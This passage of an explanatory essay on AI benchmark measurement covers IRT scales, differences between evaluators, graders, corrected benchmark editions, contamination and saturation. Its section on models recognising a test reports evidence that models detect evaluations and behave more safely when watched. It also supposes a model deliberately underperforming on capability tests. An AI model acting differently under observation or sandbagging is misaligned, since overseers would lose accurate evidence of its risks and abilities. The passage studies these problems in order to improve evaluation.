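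Linking tests through shared models assumes that one number describes a model's ability on every test, which Ho and colleagues say is not true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests how well models recognize places from images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two components explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

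These differences can bias the links between tests as well as the models' own scores. Suppose a coding test and a vision test are equally difficult for a typical model, but the only models that took both are 0.3 logits better than their own average at coding and 0.3 logits worse at vision. The fit would place the vision test 0.6 logits above the coding test. A model that took only the vision test would then look 0.6 logits too strong compared with one that took only the coding test. Linking the tests through models from several developers would reduce this error if those models had different strengths.

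A single scale works much worse for safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on the eight safety benchmarks separately and then looked for common factors. One factor explained 47% of the variation, and three, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that reliably refused harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, so higher ability on HarmBench went with lower ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. To put both benchmarks on one scale, an evaluator would have to decide whether refusing more or refusing less counts as safer.

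### The CAISI scale

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, built its scale from individual tasks. In a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, CAISI (2026) fitted the one-parameter statistical model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, choosing this version because it was simple and predicted well. It controlled token budgets, used the same kind of agent software throughout, and gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

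On this scale, a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task, so one logit is 200/ln 3, or about 182 points. The table gives the results for three of the models on nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
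| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Points on the common scale | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

DeepSeek attempted only some of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI used the statistical model to estimate that it would have scored 32% on the full set, much as an AI model's result on an item it had not tried could be predicted from the link between tests A and B.

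Opus leads DeepSeek by 199 points, so its odds of success should be about three times as high on every task. But DeepSeek did better on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics tests, though some of those gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Opus's overall lead comes mostly from cybersecurity, software and abstract reasoning. If CAISI had given mathematics half the weight instead of a fifth, Opus would probably have had a smaller lead.

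The choice of benchmarks affected the main conclusion too. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind the leading American models, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it looked about as capable as models released only two months earlier. There are good reasons to trust CAISI's figure more, since it committed to its list before seeing the results and two of its benchmarks were held out from the public. But the margins of 27 or 28 points in the table describe only the uncertainty on the chosen suite, and a different suite could shift a model by more than that.

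### Adding benchmarks to an old scale

When evaluators refit everything to add a benchmark, the old estimates change too, so a model's published ability can change even though nobody has tested it again. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues avoid this in *Growing Pains* (2026) by keeping the old item parameters fixed. They first fit a statistical model to one dataset and choose anchor items that represent it. When they add a new dataset, a group of AI models answers both the new items and the old anchors. The answers to the anchors place the AI models on the existing scale, and the answers to the new items then determine those items' parameters. Their statistical model allows ability to have several dimensions, so each item has a slope for each dimension.

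They tested the method on two collections. One had 395 models and six datasets, including WinoGrande, and the other had 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted scores were within two to three percentage points of the full results on average, and the predicted rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.9 or higher. Errors did not build up noticeably as the chain of datasets grew.

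Much of this accuracy comes from asking 100 questions, however one chooses them. On the six datasets, a simple average over 100 random questions gave a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.94 for the fixed anchors. On MMLU, both gave 0.98. The method's greater advantage is that it keeps old and new results on one scale without rerunning the old models.

The experiment was also easier than real use, because Habba and colleagues added existing datasets in random order and used answers from a fixed collection of models. It did not test how well the old anchors would work for several new generations of models. Fixed parameters preserve any errors in the first fit, and if later models had learned the anchor items, the resulting error would carry over to each new dataset.

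### Extending the scale with new items

A scale can also run out of difficult items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which generates new items when a model goes beyond the range of the existing ones. It has separate scales for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and resisting pressure from a user to change an answer. Nine open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, attempted each item 40 times. Wang and colleagues set the average ability of these nine models to zero and kept between 183 and 416 items on each scale.

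They then held the difficulties fixed. A new model first answers items chosen to suit its estimated ability. If its ability falls outside the range of the nine original models, a search program combines requests with complications, such as a role-play or a length limit, until it finds items that the new model passes about half the time. The original models attempt these items too, which gives the new items difficulties on the old scale. This step is necessary because IRT cannot predict performance on items that were not part of the estimation, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out.

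Wang and colleagues tested how much the scale depended on the choice of models by removing each of the nine in turn. The typical item moved by about 0.1 logits, and one in twenty moved by more than 0.34 to 0.52, depending on the scale. The removed model's ability never changed by more than 0.08. Under Rasch's assumptions, changing the models used to compare the items should make no difference beyond chance. The typical movements were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as chance alone would produce, so the assumptions held only approximately.

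Extending the scale is much less certain. On harmful requests, the nine models ranged from −0.76 to 1.05, but a new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, came out at 3.60. Even the best of the nine should pass an item of that difficulty only σ(1.05 − 3.60), or about 7%, of the time, which is roughly three passes in 40 attempts. The estimated difficulty of the new items therefore depends on rare successes and on the shape of the curve far from its middle.

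After the extension, Wang and colleagues estimated Phi-4-reasoning-plus's ability to resist pressure as 2.96 logits when they combined the new items with all the old ones, and as 2.35 when they used only the old items it had met in the adaptive test. The reported standard errors were 0.02 and 0.04, but these treat the item difficulties as known. The 0.6-logit gap between the estimates is a more realistic guide to the uncertainty. The extension still helps to show that a model is above the old range, though not precisely how far above.

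### How many models does a scale need?

Giving each AI model more items makes the estimate of its ability more certain, but the estimate of an item's difficulty improves only when more models attempt the item or the same models attempt it more often. For an item that models pass about half the time, n independent attempts give a standard uncertainty of roughly 2/√n logits. With one attempt per model, that is 0.58 logits for 12 models, 0.34 for 35, and 0.04 for 3,000. These figures assume we already know the models' abilities, so the real uncertainty is larger.

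Estimating slopes takes even more data. In a small group, every model above some ability may happen to pass an item while every model below it fails, and the best-fitting slope is then infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used the first half to pick the 25 items with the steepest estimated slopes. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated steepness on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding an assumption that extreme slopes are unlikely raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

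The models' range of ability matters as well as their number. If most of them are near the top of the scale, nearly all will pass an easy item, and their answers cannot show whether it is two logits below them or four. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting IRT models across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models, or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell-shaped distribution.

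There is probably no single minimum number of models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that 12 models were enough for stable difficulty estimates, but the researchers deliberately chose models across a wide range of ability and used each model's success rate on an item. Habba and colleagues needed about 100 models for reliable predictions on their six datasets, while 25 were enough on MMLU. CAISI's 35 models may be enough to estimate difficulties that it then averages over many tasks, but they would be a weak basis for choosing individual anchor items by their slopes.

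## How far apart are the results when the same benchmark is run by different groups?

Two groups that run the same benchmark on the same model often get different scores, and linking methods use those scores without correcting for the difference. On multiple-choice questions, recent results from developers and outsiders have usually agreed to within three percentage points. On tests where models use tools and work for a long time, the gap was seven points in one case and at least 14 in another.

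The table below is the nearest equivalent to Graham's table of the yards. Epoch AI compared scores on GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions, for eight models from different developers. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed. The scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from *Claude Sonnet 5*, an article by the software vendor Verdent, and the outside score is from the evaluation company Vals AI. Those for o3-mini come from *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online discussion in which someone from Epoch AI gave Epoch AI's figure.

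| Model | Benchmark | Developer's score | Outside score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPQA-Diamond | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | GPQA-Diamond | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPQA-Diamond | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | GPQA-Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | GPQA-Diamond | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | GPQA-Diamond | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
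| DeepSeek R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | GPQA-Diamond | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 69.8% | +7.4 |
| o3-mini | FrontierMath | 25% or more | 11% | +14 or more |

Epoch AI treated its own scores as the baseline, much as the Royal Society treated the Exchequer rod. But a developer may know better than an outsider how to get good results from its model, so a positive difference doesn't show which group is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three explanations for OpenAI's higher results with o3-mini: better agent software, more computing, or a different set of problems (180, where Epoch AI used 290). OpenAI had also announced a score of 10% or less for o3-mini, which is close to Epoch AI's.

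### How much of the gap is chance?

If a benchmark's items are a random draw from a wider population, and a model answers 75% of 500 items correctly, the standard error (the standard uncertainty due to sampling) is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

Two independent scores near 75% would each have this error, so their difference would have a standard error of about 1.9 × √2, or 2.7 points. Only a gap of more than twice that, about 5.4 points, would be clearly larger than chance would produce. But two evaluators who run the same benchmark can compare their results item by item, because they use the same items, and this usually reduces the error in the difference.

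Suppose evaluator A records 375 successes and evaluator B records 360, a gap of three points. On 35 items only A records a success, and on 20 only B does. If the two setups were equivalent, each of these 55 items would be as likely to favour A as B. The standard error of the gap is:

√(35 + 20 − 15² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

The gap is therefore about two standard errors, which would be fairly rare by chance. Someone with only the two totals would have calculated a standard error of 2.8 points and dismissed the gap as noise.

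NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3) shows that the correct standard error depends on which accuracy the evaluator wants to measure. A model might always solve 350 of 500 items, never solve 100, and solve the other 50 half the time, for an average of 75%. Only the results on those 50 items change from run to run, so one run's standard error for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on exactly these items) is √(50 × 0.25) / 500, or 0.7 points. For generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of items), it is 1.9 points. Ten runs would reduce the first error to 0.2 points but the second only to about 1.8.

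This distinction weakens Epoch AI's main finding about GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in any of its eight comparisons and concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. But its standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points are close to what we would expect if the 198 questions were a random draw, even though both sides used the same questions. The test could easily have missed a real difference of two points between setups. Excluding Mistral, six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI found, and the average difference was 1.1 points. Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are compatible with a small advantage for developers.

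Agents' scores can vary considerably between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two kinds of agent software. The score from a single run through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model's output nearly deterministic. If each run's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so the 7.4-point gap for Sonnet 4.5 is probably not just due to chance.

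Two runs can also get the same score by solving different problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but it solved only four of them both times.

### Prompts and the extraction of answers

In 2023 Hugging Face, which ran a leaderboard of open models, investigated why Meta's LLaMA 65B scored about 64% on the general-knowledge test MMLU with one program and 49% with another. The first program checked which answer letter the model chose, while the second compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each answer.

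Prompts probably matter less now for simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four programs that run GPQA-Diamond with differently worded instructions and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much.

The effect was clearer in mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model scored 5% to 10% lower on three mathematics benchmarks without its developer's prompt. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, each with its own label. The labels may have helped the model reason, or they may only have made its final answer easier for the grader to find. In the second case, the lower scores would be due more to the grader missing answers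 than to the model's mathematics.

### Agent software, tools and budgets

The choice of agent software affects scores much more than the prompt does. Epoch AI found that switching the software changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

Results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well agents use a computer's command line, suggest that no single correction would remove this effect. The table compares Terminus 2, an agent from the benchmark's team, with each model developer's own agent. The scores come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, except those for Claude Fable 5, which are from The Aggregate Digest (2026).

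| Model | With Terminus 2 | With the developer's agent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 65.8% | −8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6% | 65.8% | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 68.9% | +2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% | +2.7 |

The margins of error on the first three models' scores are about three points, so only the gap for Gemini 3 Pro is clearly larger than the noise. That gap is large enough to change the ranking, since Gemini 3 Pro leads Opus 4.7 by 7.8 points when both use Terminus 2 but trails it by 3.1 when each uses its developer's agent. An evaluator who switches agents may need a different correction for every model, whereas a single correction was enough for the Guildhall yard.

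In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI noted that its own SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It attributed the difference to its system prompt, agent software and token budget, but did not measure the effect of each separately. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task, counted using a weighting formula. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives a limit of two million uncached tokens plus 20 million tokens read from a cache of text already processed. The two limits aren't directly comparable, but Epoch AI's is high enough that models rarely reach it.

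Epoch AI has also changed its own setup. In November 2025, it increased the token budget for FrontierMath tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. In February 2026, it upgraded its agent software, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It gave the new setup a new version number, re-evaluated key models and stopped showing the old results on its default graph.

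Even the computer an agent runs on can affect its score. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a six-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least computing resources. To avoid this problem, the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are first run with more time, processing power and memory than they need, and the limits are then set so that they don't affect the results.

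### Access to the model

Many companies host open models, and some run them better than others. Epoch AI tested several models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut responses short or returned nothing, and one ran gpt-oss at the same reasoning level regardless of what the evaluators requested. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, so the differences partly reflect the hosts' reliability rather than the quality of their responses. Scores can also depend on the interface used to reach a model. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and a widely used standard one on tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated user.

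Failed requests can make a low score hard to interpret. When Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally had to mark these as wrong. It reported a score of 2%, or one problem. If the model had also solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely, but the usual standard error of two points does not account for the uncertainty from these errors.

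CAISI runs open models on its own servers instead of using outside hosts. To check for configuration errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result for V4 Pro. It did the same for GLM-5.2 with GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test, also to check that storing the model's weights at lower precision had not reduced performance.

This check resembles measuring a gauge block before using a ruler. It would catch a serious fault, such as responses that stop too early, but would probably miss a loss of one or two points, since CAISI's standard error on GPQA-Diamond is about two points. Evaluators also learn little from it about agent software, which multiple-choice questions don't use. If an evaluator keeps adjusting the setup until the score matches the developer's figure, the result is no longer independent of the developer.

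### Counting the items and the marks

Groups that report scores on the same benchmark may leave out different items. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, but Epoch AI uses 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Leaving out 16 items could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved all the rest and none of those 16. The effect seems tiny in practice, since GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on all 500 items and would have scored 59.8% on Epoch AI's 484.

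The rule for combining marks can matter more. For ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, CAISI reports the mean score across tasks, which differs from the official method. Suppose a model solves the only question in one task and one of the three questions in another. Its mean score across tasks is (1 + 1/3) / 2, or 67%, but it has solved only two of the four questions, or 50%. A reader who compared one model's mean across tasks with another model's share of questions solved might see a difference between the models where there was none.

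CAISI's May report describes the SWE-bench Verified score as the percentage of tasks solved, but its July report describes it as the percentage of relevant test cases that the modified code passed. The July description would give partial credit to a repair that passed nine tests out of ten. The scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are the same in both reports apart from rounding, so one description is probably imprecise. Most of the standard errors in the July report match what all-or-nothing scoring of 489 tasks would produce, which favours the May description.

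### Graders

A new grader can change a score even when every response stays the same. Epoch AI says that the choice of AI grader can have a sizeable effect on benchmarks such as SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Take a model that really gets 75% of the items right. One grader rejects 2% of the right answers and accepts 2% of the wrong ones. Its replacement rejects 6% and accepts 1%. The reported scores are:

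First grader: 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 74.0%

Replacement: 0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.01 ≈ 70.8%

The replacement grader lowers this model's score by about 3.2 points, but lowers the score of a model that gets 25% right by only about 1.8. Evaluators can measure the change by having both graders mark the same stored responses from a range of models.

Stored responses also let evaluators correct old scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems on FrontierMath's hardest tier. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the stored responses, and five versions of OpenAI's models each got credit for one more problem, worth about 2.1 points. The other was in the problem's wording, so Epoch AI had to rerun models on the corrected problem, and it did so only for those that had scored above 10%.

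### Corrected editions

An incorrect answer key penalises models that solve the problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a much larger repair in June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's 350 problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. The table gives scores before and after the repair. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems. The old scores for GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and the new ones from The Aggregate Digest. Both scores for GPT-5.5 come from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a marketing agency.

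| Model | Problems | Old edition | Corrected edition | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 82.5% | about +32 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 38% | 58.5% | about +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% | +37.1 |

The corrections could account for all of GPT-5.4 Pro's gain on Tiers 1–3. The model went from about 145 solved problems to 235, and Epoch AI had corrected 123 in those tiers. GPT-5.5's gain on Tier 4 is harder to explain this way. The model went from 17 solved problems to 29 or 30, but Epoch AI had corrected only 12, so it would have had to solve all of them. A different setup or a lucky run may have helped.

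Digital Applied reports that, according to Epoch AI, the rankings stayed similar. Even so, GPT-5.4 Pro led GPT-5.5 by one problem in the old edition of Tier 4 and trailed it by 14 points in the new one. Each new score has a standard error of seven or eight points, so this reversal might be due to chance.

Other benchmarks have had smaller repairs. Snorkel AI compared editions 2.0 and 2.1 of Terminal-Bench for 14 combinations of model and agent. Most scores were higher on 2.1, by up to 12.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed more tasks but also removed those that models had largely mastered, and the removal alone would lower the average score. A score therefore needs to be reported with the benchmark's edition number.

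If weaker models usually give a benchmark item's listed answer and stronger ones usually don't, the listed answer, or key, is probably wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, based a statistical test on this pattern. For each item, they fitted one curve on which the chance of giving the listed answer rises towards certainty as a model's ability increases, and another on which it falls towards zero, then checked which fitted better. They applied the test to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. It flagged 874 items, of which 81% had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. An AI model judged the keys, so these percentages are approximate.

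Land and Bikel also found that newer benchmarks contained mistakes copied from older ones. Two benchmarks that share a faulty source can agree and both be wrong, just as two yards copied from the same bad rod would.

Some faults are harder to correct than a wrong answer key. Epoch AI has estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's items contain errors. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tests that require details missing from the problem statement. A model can write a reasonable fix and still fail such a test, and the choice of agent software may affect how often the model guesses the missing detail.

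### Joint tests by national institutes

National metrology institutes look for differences between laboratories by having each of them measure the same object. Each laboratory reports a value x and a margin U, usually two standard uncertainties, and the organisers compare its value with a reference:

E = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

If E is between −1 and 1, the laboratory agrees with the reference within the stated margins. For example, a benchmark score of 70% ± 3 against a reference of 75% ± 3 gives E = −5/4.24, or about −1.2, so the laboratory should look for a cause. When everyone runs the same benchmark items, the margins should exclude uncertainty from the choice of items. Including it would make the margins too wide, and real differences between setups would look like agreement.

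AI institutes have started to run joint exercises. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for the network now called NAAIMES, covering academic knowledge, hallucination and performance in several languages. The institutes reported that small differences in method, and in how they had optimised the model to run, could affect the results. An exercise in 2025 tested agents.

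The first exercise was a pilot, meant mainly to improve methods. To produce a table like Graham's, each institute would have to test the same frozen model on the same items twice, once with a common setup and once with its own, and publish the results for each item. Differences under the common setup would come from chance, hardware or mistakes in running the test. Any further differences would show how much the institutes' choices of prompt, agent, budget and grader had changed the score.

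## Why can an unchanged test come to measure something else?

Use can change a yard bar, and wear probably lengthened the Guildhall's bed. But a worn bed is too long for everyone who measures with it, so one correction fixes every result. An AI model, unlike a bolt of cloth, can learn from the test used to measure it. If a published item enters a model's training data, the item becomes easier for that model but not for others, so no single correction works for all of them.

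A score can also lose its meaning even if the test hasn't leaked. Developers may pick the version of a model that happens to suit the test, models may become too good for the test to tell them apart, or models may detect that they are being tested.

### Copies of the test in the training data

Two models with an ability of 1 logit should each solve an item with a difficulty of 2 logits about 27% of the time, since σ(1 − 2) ≈ 0.27. If one of them learns the answer and then succeeds 98% of the time, the item's difficulty for that model has in effect fallen by nearly five logits, to −2.9.

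The effect on the total depends on how many items leaked. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a benchmark unaided and has memorised a random fifth of the items:

score = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%

Another model might score 68% through ability alone, and nothing in the two totals would distinguish them.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on dozens of small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, trained on data that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

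A few copies may do little harm if enough other training follows. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that the effect of a minor leak on a billion-parameter model almost completely disappeared during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Leaks in later stages have less time to fade. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in data used late in the training of Olmo 3, an open model. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

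Evaluators sometimes reword test questions to detect memorisation, expecting a model that only remembers the originals to do worse. This check can entirely fail to detect that a model was trained on the test questions. In one experiment in *CleanScore* (2026), training a model on 100 test questions raised its accuracy by 49 points on the original wording and 51 points on reworded versions.

### Near copies

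A developer can find exact copies of benchmark problems with a text search, but the search will miss reworded versions. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for these near copies in Olmo 3's training data, which is public. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the later training data, and used an AI model to judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one near copy, as did 76% of the problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The most effective standard filter removed only 6.5% of the near copies.

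The researchers then measured the effect on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then trained them again with 500 of those examples replaced by four near copies of each puzzle in half the benchmark. The models scored 13 to 17 points higher on that half after the second training than after the first. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, which had no copies of any kind in the added data.

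The models had therefore learned something about MuSR puzzles in general, which made the whole test easier. They improved little or not at all on a related set of detective puzzles, although Olmo 3 did so badly on those that a small improvement would have been hard to see. A higher MuSR score would then be poor evidence of better reasoning elsewhere. Near copies of MBPP problems, however, raised Olmo 3's accuracy on another programming test from 55% to 67%, which looks more like ordinary learning.

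The rate of four copies per puzzle came from an estimate for MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues found no near copies of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so the experiment is better evidence of how near copies can affect scores than of how much they have inflated published MuSR scores.

### Choosing the version that scores best

A developer can also raise a score without any model having seen the items. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally good at repairing software in general, but each happens to suit one benchmark's items slightly better or worse, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above the typical version, and the best of a hundred about 2.5 points above. If the developer releases the highest-scoring version, it will keep its lead whenever anyone runs the same items, but lose it on new ones. The items are no easier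 for models in general, but the score now partly reflects how many versions the developer tried.

The Exchequer's bed was slightly too long, so it could have misled a maker of yards in the same way. A maker who cut ten rods and submitted the one that fitted most snugly would probably have chosen one that was too long.

To measure this bias, an outsider would need the scores of the rejected versions, which developers have little reason to publish.

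### Saturation

A saturated benchmark can no longer separate the best models. Its items may be exactly as difficult as they always were, but the models' ability has moved past them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. For each one they took the gap between the best score and the fifth best, divided it by its standard error to get R, and calculated an index:

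saturation = e^(−R²)

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. The index uses a standard error calculated as if a test with n items had only √n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. This choice can change the index from very low to high. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 87% on 400 items. With all 400 items, the standard error of the gap is 2.2 points and the index is 0.005. If the test is treated as having 20 items, the standard error is 9.7 points and the index is 0.77.

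When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the ranking from least to most saturated changed little. The claim that about half of benchmarks are saturated therefore has much weaker support than the finding that some are more saturated than others. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but that trend was not statistically significant.

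Saturation at the top is an extreme case of a more general problem. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* proves that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty where a test has no items, the improvement can go undetected no matter how often evaluators repeat the test. New items can fill the gap, but models may soon saturate those too. METR published an expanded set of tasks in January 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already calls the set nearly saturated.

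Once models solve almost every sound item, faulty items account for more of the remaining errors. If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake will score about 95%. A model that scores 98% has given some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it memorized them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, which cloth measured against a yard cannot do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of recognition inside six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier correctly identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time at the best layer of every model, compared with 50% for guessing. In *EvalDetectBench*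 (2026), 12 models read transcripts from 13 benchmarks and from real use, and scored above 75% on the same measure.

A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. It also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. METR is more worried, and reports that AI systems typically recognise when someone is testing them and behave better when they do. There is also some causal evidence. *EvalDetectBench* reports that Anthropic changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

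Even a small change in behaviour could matter for a safety benchmark. If a model is more careful when it thinks someone is checking, and gives harmful responses to 1% of requests in a test but 3% in real use, the test understates the risk by a factor of three, even if every item is sound and the grader makes no mistakes. A model that deliberately failed items on a capability test would instead score below its ability, and the items would look harder than they are.

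### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem gives an agent the project's code and a description of the fault, and hidden tests check the agent's repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three people checking each one. The review ruled out 68% of them, mostly because of vague descriptions or unfair tests, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

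The benchmark became a standard part of new model announcements. OpenAI had warned at the benchmark's launch that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen the problems. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), including tests that required a function name the description never mentioned. If no model could pass any of those 82, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, so the slowdown might have had little to do with the models.

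However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description did not call for. The model's reasoning included a statement that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The technology site All Things How later reported a score of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. If that covers all 500 problems, Opus failed only 62, so it passed at least 20 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of these may have been just very difficult, or a model may have guessed the right name, but memorization is a likely explanation for part of the total.

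OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. This is good evidence that they had seen those problems, but it does not show how much this raised their scores.

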